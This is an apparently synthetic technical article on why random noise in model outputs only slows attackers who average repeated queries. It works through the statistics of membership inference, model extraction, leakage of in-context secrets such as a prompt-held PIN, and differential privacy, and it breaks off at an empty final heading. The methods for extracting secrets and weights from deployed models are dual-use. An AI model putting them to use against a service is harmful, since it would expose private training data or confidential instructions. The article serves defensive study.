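# Why random noise in model outputs is a weak defence against repeated queries, and what it costs in answer quality

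## What repeated queries can reveal and how outputs are randomised

A company that offers a machine-learning model as an online service keeps the model on its own servers, and customers send it queries (a question, an image, a set of test results) and receive answers. The company usually wants to keep private the records used for training, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and any confidential instructions it has given the model. Every answer depends slightly on these things. A single answer seldom reveals much, but someone who collects hundreds or thousands of answers can combine them statistically and infer things that no single answer reveals.

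One proposed defence is output randomisation, which covers any step that makes a model's answers partly random. A provider can sample a language model's words more randomly, or add small random numbers to the scores that a classifier returns. The random variation is meant to hide the faint signal an attacker is looking for. It does make the attacker's work harder, but people disagree about how much harder, and about how much it worsens the answers honest customers get.

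### From logits to a token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

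pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In this formula, zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which divides every logit. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one. The software then uses a pseudo-random number generator to pick one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Temperature 2 halves the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The most likely token now appears about half the time instead of two-thirds, and the least likely appears about twice as often as before.

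A higher temperature T makes the token probabilities more even but doesn't change their order. Anyone who knows T and has good estimates of the probabilities can undo this, because the gap between two tokens' logits equals T times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the first two tokens at temperature 2, the gap is 2 × ln(0.51/0.31), or about 1.

Greedy output skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest logit. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that setting T to zero in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software that offers "temperature 0" usually switches to greedy or nearly greedy output. Even then, a hosted model can vary slightly from run to run, because other requests in the same batch and low-level numerical details change the probabilities a little. Apart from these small variations, the same prompt always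 produces the same logits, and only the draw is random. Sending one prompt a thousand times therefore gives a thousand first tokens drawn from the same distribution.

Classifiers, which sort inputs into classes such as "benign" and "malignant", use the same softmax over a much shorter list. They normally return the most likely class as a label, often with the probabilities as confidence scores. This involves no random sampling, so a classifier's answers are random only if someone adds randomness.

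### What an attacker might be after

The US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems lists five targets that anyone able to send queries can attack (NIST, 2025).

- The membership of a training record. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a rare disease, a "yes" amounts to a diagnosis.
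- Memorised training text. Given the opening words of a passage about some person, a language model will sometimes complete it with the email address or phone number that followed in its training data.
- The model's weights or design. Model extraction means copying a model, or recovering facts about its weights, from its answers. One attack in the catalogue worked out the width of the internal layers of commercial language models, which their makers had not published.
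- An in-context secret, which is confidential text in a model's prompt that the model has instructions not to reveal. A customer's account PIN in an assistant's memory file is an example, and it is the one that *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) uses, probing the assistant with requests for random numbers.
- The decision boundary, the line at which a small change to an input flips a classifier's answer. Someone who wants a malicious file to pass as harmless has to find out which changes carry it across.

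Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, and an attacker who sees the confidence scores can exploit the difference. The gap between training records and new ones can be very wide. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier trained on Texas hospital discharge data that got 99.98% of its training records right but only 51.59% of new ones.

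The in-context secret is the least obvious of the five, because the model can follow its instructions exactly and still leak the secret. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked for ten random even numbers at temperature 1. The PIN slightly changes how likely the model is to produce each number. They discarded every list that contained the PIN or anything close to it, then calculated how probable the remaining lists would be under each candidate PIN. In a trial on 12 PINs, they never identified the right one from one to three lists. With about twenty lists, they recovered 24 of 50 new PINs exactly, out of 10,000 possibilities. The calculation needs a copy of the model's weights, which outsiders have for open models but not for most commercial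 ones, so the result is a worst case. It is still a clear example of how leakage can accumulate across ordinary random samples.

### What the attacker can see and do

An attacker gathers evidence faster when each answer contains more information. Some attackers see only a language model's text or a classifier's labels. Others also see confidence scores or, for language models, logprobs (the logarithms of token probabilities), which some interfaces return alongside the text. A single answer with logprobs directly gives token probabilities that a text-only attacker would have to estimate from many samples. Researchers who study misleading inputs similarly distinguish score-based attacks from decision-based attacks, which use only labels. Score-based attacks usually need fewer queries, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues,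 2026).

Interfaces also differ in how much control they give the user. Some let the user set the temperature, so an attacker can remove a defence based on high temperature by lowering it. Others have withdrawn the setting. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the parameters that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Logprobs have become scarcer too. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that logprobs are unavailable for reasoning models, although the same user still got some from GPT-5.1.

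The attacker's basic moves are to repeat a query word for word and to send a variant that should have the same or nearly the same answer. The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can afford or the provider allows. An averaging attack combines many answers to the same or equivalent questions so that the noise cancels out.

Attackers often don't need to repeat the exact same query to average out noise. A standard score-based attack on an image classifier nudges the image in many random directions, records how the score changes each time, and averages the results to estimate which direction lowers the score fastest. Every query is different, but averaging over more directions still makes the estimate steadier. This matters because some defences rely on repetition being rare. Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*,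 concede that an attacker who could send one query many times might average away their noise, but they assume that services log or limit queries closely enough to prevent this. NIST, however, warns that motivated attackers with good resources can get around such limits.

### Where the noise goes in

The obvious way to randomise a language model's output is to raise the temperature, since the model already samples its tokens at random. A provider that returns labels can occasionally return a wrong one. Most of the research concerns scores. Forough and Haddadi add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the logits, in an amount that depends on how uncertain the model is about the query, and then smooth the result. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) does something similar for models that look for security flaws in code. *Boundary-targeted Membership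 Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, to the logits of classifiers that screen for harmful content. Javeri and colleagues describe another design that multiplies all the logits by a random number, which in effect changes the temperature with every query.

A defence can also add noise before the model computes any scores. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add it to internal features, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add it to the input. In both designs, the noise passes through the rest of the network and causes a random change in the answer.

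For repeated queries, where the noise is added matters less than whether it changes when the same query is sent again. With fresh noise, the system draws new noise for every query, so the same query gets different answers. With fixed noise, the system computes the noise from the query and a secret key, so the same query always gets the same perturbed answer. Ordinary temperature sampling uses fresh noise. The noise would become fixed if the provider derived the random generator's starting value from the prompt and a secret key.

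For each query, MemGuard, a defence by Jia and colleagues, prepares one misleading change to the scores and applies it with probability p; otherwise it returns the true scores. If p were 0.3 and the system drew a new random number each time, an attacker who sent the same query a hundred times would see two different answers, one perhaps 29 times and the other 71. Because the method is public, the attacker could calculate p from the distance between the two answers and so know that the rarer one was altered. Jia and colleagues therefore fix the random number for each query. They round the query, compute a hash of it (a scrambled fingerprint that is always the same for the same input) and use the hash to start the random generator. The rounding keeps an attacker from getting a new random number by changing the query slightly. The scheme has no secret key, so the attacker can reproduce the random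 number, but cannot calculate p because that requires both answers and only one ever appears.

### The appeal of noise, and the claim against it

Most alternatives to output noise are slow or reduce accuracy. Training with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the distribution of outputs, often reduces accuracy considerably. Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to withstand misleading inputs by generating them during training, is slow and tends to lower accuracy on normal inputs. A provider has to do both before releasing the model, but can add noise afterwards with a few lines of code around the finished system. Nguyen and colleagues call their method "plug-and-play" and present it as suitable for any pretrained model. The Laplace noise for safety classifiers needs neither retraining nor access to the training data, which is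 convenient for a company that bought its model from someone else.

Random noise does give some protection. An attack that would have succeeded with a given number of queries on clean answers may well fail with the same number on noisy ones, and long runs of similar queries take time and can arouse suspicion. A test that holds the number of queries constant will show the defence working.

This section examines the claim that fresh noise only multiplies the queries an attack needs by a finite factor, while giving every honest user a noisier answer. If an attack takes n queries against clean answers, it takes k × n against noisy ones, where k grows with the size of the noise relative to the signal. The attacker can recover the lost precision by averaging more answers, but an ordinary user asks once and gets a single noisy answer. Some designs, such as MemGuard, reduce this harm by never changing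 the top label, so that only users who rely on the scores are affected.

Javeri and colleagues state that random perturbations of the output do not stop a determined attacker who can average over them or raise the budget. They have an interest in saying so because they are arguing for a rival defence without randomness, but Nguyen and colleagues, who design noise defences, support the point by assuming in their analysis that the noisy model's average answer equals the clean model's answer. Under this assumption, the noise introduces no systematic error for the user, but an attacker who averages repeated answers will converge on the clean answer.

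The number of queries needed, k, can be finite but still very large. If k is a million and the provider can enforce a limit of a thousand queries per attacker, the defence holds against that attack, even if unlimited queries would defeat it. The claim also does not cover noise that shifts the average answer, because averaging then converges to something other than the truth. Nor does it cover fixed noise, which exact repetition cannot reduce.

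## How averaging removes independent noise

Elementary statistics is enough to calculate k, the factor by which noise multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs. The calculation differs for numbers, labels and text, but in each case independent errors partly cancel as the attacker adds up more outputs, while the signal grows.

### Noisy numbers

Suppose a classifier's confidence score for a record would be 0.90 if the record was in the training data and 0.88 if it was not. The provider adds independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each answer. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n answers has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n and standard deviation σ/√n. Averaging a hundred answers reduces the standard deviation to σ/10.

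To decide between two values that lie Δ apart, the attacker checks which side of the midpoint the average falls on. The decision is wrong only if the average strays more than Δ/2 in the wrong direction. The average of many independent errors follows a bell curve, which strays more than z standard deviations to one side with some probability α. For α = 1%, z is 2.33. The attacker needs zσ/√n to be no larger than Δ/2, and solving for n gives

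n = (2zσ/Δ)²

With σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.02, the noise is five times the gap, and an attacker with one answer would guess right only 54% of the time. About 540 answers bring the error rate down to 1% on each side. If the provider doubles σ to 0.2, the attacker needs about 2,160 answers for the same error rate. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% at σ = 0.1 takes fewer answers, about 950.

Cryptographers know this square law from timing attacks, in which an attacker works out a secret key from how long a device takes to use it. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, Kocher considers random delays as a defence, using the example of an attack that succeeds with 1,000 measurements when the timings have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second raises the number of measurements needed to about ten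 million, but also makes every legitimate operation several seconds slower on average. Kocher concedes that most attackers probably couldn't gather ten million measurements, but says that cryptographers don't usually consider such a margin adequate.

The number of measurements an attacker needs also depends on the technique. *An Efficient Method for Random Delay* cites a result on power analysis, which reads a key from a chip's electricity use. The number of recordings needed grows with the square of the delay's variance, but if the attacker sums the signal over a stretch of time, it grows only in proportion to the variance, σ², as in the square law.

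### Flipped labels

A provider that returns only a yes-or-no label can return the wrong one with probability ρ. The attacker sends the query n times and takes the majority answer. Each answer is right with probability 1 − ρ, so the expected share of right answers exceeds one half by ½ − ρ, and the vote fails only if the actual share falls short by at least that much. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray, limits the probability of this to exp(−2n(½ − ρ)²), which is the same as exp(−n(1 − 2ρ)²/2). Setting this equal to a tolerable error δ gives

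n = 2 ln(1/δ) / (1 − 2ρ)²

For ρ = 0.4 and δ = 1%, the bound gives n of about 230, while a direct calculation gives about 130. At ρ = 0.1, 15 answers are enough, while at ρ = 0.49 the bound rises to about 23,000. It becomes infinite only at ρ = ½, where every label is random and the service is useless to everyone.

### Extracting a whole model

An attacker who wants to copy a model needs many correct labels, and one wrong label can send the search in the wrong direction. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, prove that constant flipping doesn't prevent this. They start from any extraction attack that needs q clean labels and have the attacker repeat each query and take the most common answer. All q votes have to come out right, so each may fail with probability at most δ/q, which puts ln(q/δ) where the single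 vote had ln(1/δ). The total number of queries is then at most

8 / (1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ)

The constant is 8 instead of 2 because their proof uses a looser inequality. For a given ρ, the noise multiplies the number of queries by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of q. The result holds for any randomised labelling whose chance of error on every input is below one half by at least some fixed margin. With more than two classes, voting can work even when most answers are wrong. For example, a true label that appears 40% of the time still wins if the wrong answers are spread evenly over nine other classes.

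In practice, the attack needed far fewer queries than the bound allows. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked a linear classifier with 64 inputs, trained on a dataset of digits. Without noise, they extracted it almost exactly with 900 queries, which would have cost $0.09 at Amazon's price at the time. With 40% of the labels flipped, they needed 36,546 queries, or $3.65. That is about 41 times as many, while the bound allows about 2,300 times as many at δ = 1%. They needed fewer because their learning algorithm was designed for noisy labels and uses each answer more efficiently than voting does.

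They recommend noise that depends on the input, and tested a design by Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang. The server learns a distribution of accurate linear classifiers, draws a new one for every query and returns its label. Nearly all of these classifiers agree far from the decision boundary, so ordinary users see few errors, but the classifiers split almost evenly close to it. Efficient extraction algorithms search for the boundary, so most of their queries fall where ρ is close to one half and sometimes above it. Neither voting nor the noise-tolerant algorithm recovered the classifier.

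Randomising the labels blocked the efficient algorithms for extracting a linear classifier, but a cruder attack based on averaging still worked. The attacker draws inputs at random from all directions, multiplies each by its returned label (+1 or −1), and averages the results. Because labels are right slightly more often than wrong, everything cancels except the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Getting within an error of about 0.1 took at most 10,000 queries, and an error of about 0.001 took around ten million, which would have cost about $1,000. The number of queries grows with the inverse square of the error, as in the σ/√n argument, whereas the efficient algorithms need only a few more queries for each extra digit of accuracy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues still call data-dependent randomisation the most promising direction for a defence, but their analysis of it covers linear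 classifiers and leaves neural networks as an open problem.

*CREDIT* (2026), a scheme for proving that a surrogate was copied from a particular model, objects that averaging leaves an attacker with fewer different inputs. On a fixed query budget, repeating each query m times divides both the variance of the noise and the number of different inputs by m. In its tests, the surrogate got considerably worse as m rose. This is good evidence that exact repetition wastes queries when the goal is to copy a model, but weaker evidence that noise protects the model, because an attacker can use every query on a new input and average out the noise while training the surrogate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that learning methods for numerical outputs already tolerate noise in this way and don't need repeated queries. Repetition matters more to an attacker who wants one fact, such as whether a particular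 record was in the training data.

### How evidence adds up across sampled text

An attacker can average the evidence in a language model's sampled answers, even though the answers are words. Suppose the model's context contains either secret A or secret B, and the attacker can work out how probable each answer would be under either one. The log-likelihood ratio of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under B to its probability under A, and it measures how strongly the answer favours B over A. The probabilities of independent answers multiply, so their log-likelihood ratios add.

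Suppose an answer starts with a certain token with probability 0.50 under secret A and 0.52 under secret B. An attacker can compare the two secrets by adding up the log-likelihood ratio of B to A over many answers. The total rises by ln(0.52/0.50), or 0.039, when an answer starts with that token and falls by 0.041 when it doesn't. If the secret is B, the average gain is only 0.0008 per answer, with a standard deviation of 0.04. After 10,000 answers, however, the expected total is 8 and its standard deviation is only 4. A total of 8 means the answers are about 3,000 times more probable under B than under A.

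No other way of combining the answers has a lower average error than comparing the likelihood ratio with a suitable threshold. As Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, recount, its error rate falls roughly as e^(−nC), where C is a quantity called the Chernoff information:

C = −ln min Σₓ p(x)ˢ q(x)¹⁻ˢ, taking the minimum over s between 0 and 1

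Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the two secrets. C is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Reaching an error rate of δ takes about ln(1/δ)/C answers. For the token with probabilities 0.50 and 0.52, C is about 0.0002, so the formula gives 23,000 answers for a 1% error rate. The true figure is nearer 13,500 because the formula uses only the rate at which the error declines and ignores a constant factor.

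Pensia and colleagues show that this rule is accurate up to a constant factor when the two secrets are equally likely beforehand, but can overestimate the number when one is much rarer. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds that allow for unequal starting odds and differ by about a factor of four.

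Having many candidate secrets helps the defender only modestly. To pick one PIN out of 10,000, the attacker has to rule out 9,999 others, and the allowed error for each has to be about 10,000 times smaller. Since the error falls exponentially with n, this only replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(10,000/δ). For δ = 1%, the number of answers needed triples, provided each wrong PIN is as easy to rule out as B was in the two-secret case.

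The attacker still has to find the probabilities. Bhardwaj and colleagues had the model's weights, so they computed the average log-probability per token of each list under each candidate PIN and summed these across lists. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, the attacker does not have the weights and sees only text. Before the attack, the attacker queries the same public model many times with secrets they chose in the prompt, and trains a second model to recognise how the answers vary with the secret.

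Repeated sampling can also recover token probabilities that an interface withholds. The share of samples in which a token appears estimates its probability p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which again has the form σ/√n. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tried this on OLMo-7B, an open language model. The correlation was 0.71 with one sample per passage, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. Sixteen samples give a poor estimate for any one token, but the paper's test needs only a rough ranking over millions of passages, so the errors average out across passages.

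Sampling is much less efficient for rare outputs. If a model reproduces a memorised passage with probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, an attacker needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a search that uses the model's token probabilities directly. In one example, the search gave a lower bound of about 1% for p with about as much compute as 20 samples, while drawing 20 samples produced no copy. Withholding token probabilities therefore has some value as a defence.

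### What temperature does to the number of queries

Raising the temperature weakens the evidence in each answer. Suppose the choice is between two tokens, and the secret shifts the gap between their logits by a small amount d. Temperature T divides the logits, so the shift becomes d/T, and the probability p of the first token changes by about p(1 − p)d/T. Each sample either contains that token or does not, which gives it a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Putting these into the formula for noisy numbers gives

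n ≈ (2z)² T² / (p(1 − p)d²)

If p stayed the same, n would grow in proportion to T². But a higher temperature also moves p closer to one half, which makes p(1 − p) larger and offsets part of the increase. The table shows the result for an attacker trying to tell a logit gap of 1.0 from a gap of 1.2, with a 1% error rate on each side.

| Temperature | Probability of first token, gap 1.0 | Probability of first token, gap 1.2 | Samples needed |
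|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.999% | about 290,000 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 91.7% | about 1,500 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 76.9% | about 2,900 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 64.6% | about 9,300 |
| 4 | 56.2% | 57.4% | about 35,000 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of samples an attacker needs by 3.2, and raising it from 2 to 4 multiplies it by 3.8, close to the factor of four that the square law predicts. Temperature 2 is a drastic setting for a language model because it makes unlikely tokens much more common at every step of a text, yet the attacker needs only about three times as many samples.

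### Why sampling can leak more than greedy output

At low temperatures the pattern reverses. At temperature 0.1 the attacker needs about a hundred times as many samples as at temperature 1, because the second token almost never appears. Sampling gradually reveals the whole distribution, but greedy output, the extreme case, shows only which token ranks first. That token is the same whether the gap is 1.0 or 1.2, so a million greedy answers would not distinguish the two.

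A single greedy answer can still reveal the secret if the secret changes which token has the highest logit, and an attacker can try many prompts to find one where two tokens are nearly tied. But repeating the same prompt adds nothing after the first answer, apart from the slight run-to-run variation that *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) also found at temperature 0.

An experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues fits this account. When they asked the model for random numbers between 1 and 10 instead of larger ones, it produced nearly identical lists whatever PIN was in its prompt. From a single list, their method then did no better than chance at identifying which of four PINs was in the prompt, or whether the prompt was empty. It had succeeded 77% of the time when the model was asked for ten even numbers below 10,000. The temperature was 1 in both cases, but the leak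 disappeared when the output barely varied.

Adding noise to a classifier that returns only labels can reveal information the labels would otherwise hide. Suppose the classifier answers "malicious" whenever a file's score exceeds 0.5. Without noise, files with scores of 0.52 and 0.58 both get that label every time, and the attacker can't tell which is closer to the boundary. If the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before comparing the score with 0.5, the first file is labelled malicious 58% of the time and the second 79%. The attacker can now use repeated queries to estimate each file's distance from the boundary, which helps in trying to push a malicious file across it.

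### Undoing bias and clipping

Even when noise shifts the average, an attacker who knows how the noise works can often calculate the true value. If the provider adds 0.05 to every score on average, the attacker subtracts 0.05 from the averaged score. If an interface flips yes-or-no answers with probability ρ, and a share r of the returned answers is "yes", then the true share is (r − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ). For example, if ρ = 0.4 and 44% of the returned answers are "yes", the true share is 20%.

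Clipping is a common source of bias. Confidence scores can't exceed 1, so a provider that adds noise to a high score has to cut off anything above 1, which lowers the average. With σ = 0.1, true scores of 0.99 and 0.97 average about 0.955 and 0.943 after clipping. The attacker can still tell them apart by computing in advance which average each true score produces. Clipping shrinks the gap from 0.020 to about 0.012, but it also reduces the spread of the noise, so the number of answers the attacker needs rises only from about 540 to 680.

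An attacker can often infer the details of the noise from the answers, even if the provider keeps them secret. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, studied an algorithm that the Australian Bureau of Statistics uses to answer queries about census data. The algorithm adds a random whole number within a limited range to each count and returns zero for small counts. Using at most 1,000 queries, they recovered the hidden range with about 90% probability for ranges of up to ±10.

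Returning zero for every small count is harder to undo than clipping at 1, because every small count then produces the same output. Asghar and Kaafar got around this by querying larger groups. An attacker can ask for the size of a large group that includes the few people of interest, then for the same group without them. Both counts are too large for the algorithm to suppress. The attacker removes the noise from each by averaging, then subtracts the second from the first to get the small count.

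Averaging cannot recover information that the same cut-off removes from every answer. Some language-model services never sample the least likely tokens, a practice that *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes as a way to avoid degenerate text. For a given prompt, no number of samples will then reveal how the probabilities of the excluded tokens differ. A secret that also affects the remaining tokens would still leak through them.

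### When averaging fails

Averaging can't recover information that isn't in the answers. If the model's outputs have the same distribution whatever the secret is, the Chernoff information is zero and no number of queries is enough. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* found something close to this in two of the eight commercial models it tested, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. On these two, the attack never did better than chance on secrets of four or more digits, and giving the attacker more training examples didn't help with two-digit secrets. The models that leaked tended to avoid producing the secret number, leaving a gap the attacker could detect, but these two hardly avoided it. The paper suggests that when there are only a few possible secrets, a developer could aim to make the outputs independent of the secret by having the model produce every possible value equally often.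 It offers no comparable method for secrets in ordinary language, where nobody can list all the possibilities.

Averaging also fails if the errors are not independent, as with fixed noise. If the noise is partly fixed, with standard deviation σ_f, and partly fresh, with standard deviation σ, the error of the average is √(σ_f² + σ²/n). More queries shrink the second term but not the first. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) makes the same point about published tables, where an attacker needs enough different figures that contain the same statistic with independent noise. Such figures often exist, and Asghar and Kaafar's attack relied on them because the Australian algorithm gives the same noise to any two questions that count exactly the same people.

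Averaging works only if the secret stays the same across queries. Kocher notes that his timing attack fails if the device uses a new secret exponent for each operation, and he suggests a related defence that disguises the exponent differently each time. For a model, this could mean replacing a password in the prompt after a certain number of queries. The protection depends on how often the secret changes. In the example with σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.02, an attacker who gets only 100 answers before the change would still guess right 84% of the time. A provider can easily replace a password, but it can't replace the model's weights as easily, and it would have to retrain the model to change whether a person's record was in the training data.

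The square law applies when the noise stays constant as the attacker keeps asking. Asghar and Kaafar consider several repairs to the census algorithm and conclude that the soundest is to increase the noise with the number of queries, as differential privacy requires. σ has to grow with √n to keep the attacker's average as uncertain after n answers as after one. A provider that expects up to 10,000 queries about the same fact would need a hundred times as much noise in each answer, including those given to people who ask only once.

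## How much noise a privacy guarantee needs

Adding more noise as the number of queries grows protects a single fact from an attacker who keeps asking about it. But an attacker can also ask thousands of different questions once each and combine the answers. Researchers have worked out how much noise databases that return noisy counts need to withstand this. Their work led to differential privacy, the strongest argument that noise can protect a secret.

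### Rebuilding a database from noisy counts

*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) models a database as a list of n secret bits, one per person, where 1 means, for example, that the person has a certain disease and 0 means that they do not. A query specifies a group of people, and the database returns the number of 1s in that group with an error of at most E. The attacker knows who is in the database and wants to learn their bits.

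Suppose first that the attacker can ask about every possible group, which takes 2ⁿ queries. The attacker then looks for a list of bits whose counts all lie within E of the database's answers. At least one exists, because the true list qualifies. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains why any other list that qualifies must be close to the truth. If a list is wrong about more than 4E people, it makes the same mistake about more than 2E of them, such as giving a 0 to people who have a 1. The attacker asked about exactly that group. The true count and the list's count for the group differ by more than 2E, so they can't both lie within E of the answer. The attacker therefore gets at most 4E people wrong. Even if every answer is off by 5% of n, the attacker still gets at least 80% of the bits right.

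Sending 2ⁿ queries is impossible in practice unless the database is very small. The attack in Dinur and Nissim's main theorem needs only about n log² n queries, or roughly a million for 10,000 people, but it requires smaller errors. The attacker chooses each group by tossing a coin for every person, then uses linear programming, a fast, standard method, to find n numbers between 0 and 1 whose sums over the groups match every answer to within E. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 recovers all but an arbitrarily small share of the bits, with overwhelming probability, if E is well below √n (formally, if E/√n shrinks towards zero as n grows).

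The √n threshold comes from choosing the groups at random. Suppose a list is wrong about m people. Chance determines how many of them fall in a given group, so the true count and the list's count typically differ by about √m/2, even when errors in the two directions balance. If the list is wrong about a tenth of 10,000 people, √m/2 is about 16. Random queries expose such a list when the error E is much smaller than this, but larger errors can hide it. In a version of the theorem by Cohen and colleagues, the number of queries is only proportional to n, and the number of wrong bits is at most proportional to E².

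Fixed noise is no defence against this attack, because the attacker never repeats a query and the theorem assumes nothing about the noise except its size. According to Cohen and colleagues, later work showed that an efficient attack succeeds even if only 75% of the answers are accurate enough. The attacker doesn't have to name individuals either. Queries such as "how many people with blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday have the disease?" can be varied enough for the attack to work.

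Some queries reveal less, such as a histogram that counts each person in only one category, which can be private with errors far below √n. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a language model, whose answers depend on its training records in a much less orderly way than a sum does. But the theorem's secret bits can represent whether each record on a public list is in the dataset, which makes the attack a form of membership inference.

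Noise above the threshold doesn't guarantee privacy either. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a database that secretly discards a random half of its records and scales up the counts from the rest. The sampling error is large enough that no one can reconstruct 75% of the bits, yet the answers can reveal everything about the people in the remaining half.

### Differential privacy

The formal definition of differential privacy compares the outputs of a randomised algorithm A on two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set S of possible outputs,

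Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number δ is a small allowance, such as one in 100,000, for cases where the limit fails. If δ is zero, the log-likelihood ratio of D to D′ lies between −ε and ε for every output. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether someone's record is in the data can then become at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain, whatever method they use. This maximum is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8.

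The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to achieve this for a count. It adds noise whose probability density at x is proportional to exp(−|x|/b), where b is the scale. Adding or removing one person changes the true count by at most 1, so the distance from any given answer to the true count also changes by at most 1, and the density at that answer changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b). Setting b = 1/ε gives the guarantee. For ε = 1, the scale is 1 and the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4, whether the database holds a hundred people or a million.

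The guarantee weakens with each further answer. If the system draws its noise independently for each answer, the probabilities of successive answers multiply. One person's record can change each probability by at most a factor of e^ε, so it can change the product of k probabilities by at most a factor of e^(kε). The total privacy loss from k answers at ε each is therefore kε. This rule, called basic composition, holds even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. To keep a total ε of 1 across 100 counts, a system has to give each count ε = 0.01, which requires noise of scale 100.

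Basic composition assumes that every answer points the same way as strongly as it can. In practice, some answers favour D and others D′, and they partly cancel. Advanced composition takes this into account. For any small δ, k answers at ε each are together (ε_total, δ)-differentially private, with

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The table shows the noise each count needs for a total ε of 1, with δ at one in 100,000 for advanced composition.

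| Number of counts | Laplace scale, basic composition | Laplace scale, advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | about 500 |

Under advanced composition, the noise grows with the square root of the number of counts, as the σ/√n argument suggests, so going from 100 counts to 10,000 increases it tenfold. For a database of 10,000 people, a noise scale of 500 is 5% of the database size and about five times its square root, so the noise that gives a guarantee is not far above the level at which Dinur and Nissim's attack stops working. Noise of scale 100 barely affects a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 30 meaningless. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about large groups much better than questions whose answers depend on a few records.

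A privacy guarantee requires noise calibrated to the effect of one record and a limit on the number of answers. The total ε is the privacy budget, and each new answer uses some of it. Once the budget runs out, the system can only repeat old noisy answers or calculate new figures from them, which reveals nothing new about the data. The budget must cover all users together, since attackers with separate accounts can pool their answers. A system that adds fresh noise at a constant level and doesn't limit queries has no finite ε.

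One way round the limit is to use the privacy budget during training. Differentially private training limits each example's influence on the weights and adds noise at every step. The guarantee then applies to the finished weights, so the model can answer any number of queries without using more of the budget. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues prove a related result in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026), for an idealised algorithm that sees example strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. A finite ε can cover all of the algorithm's outputs, even if it produces them forever. However, with k candidate languages, it can need on the order of k/ε examples, where one would be enough without privacy.

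### Guarantees for sampled text

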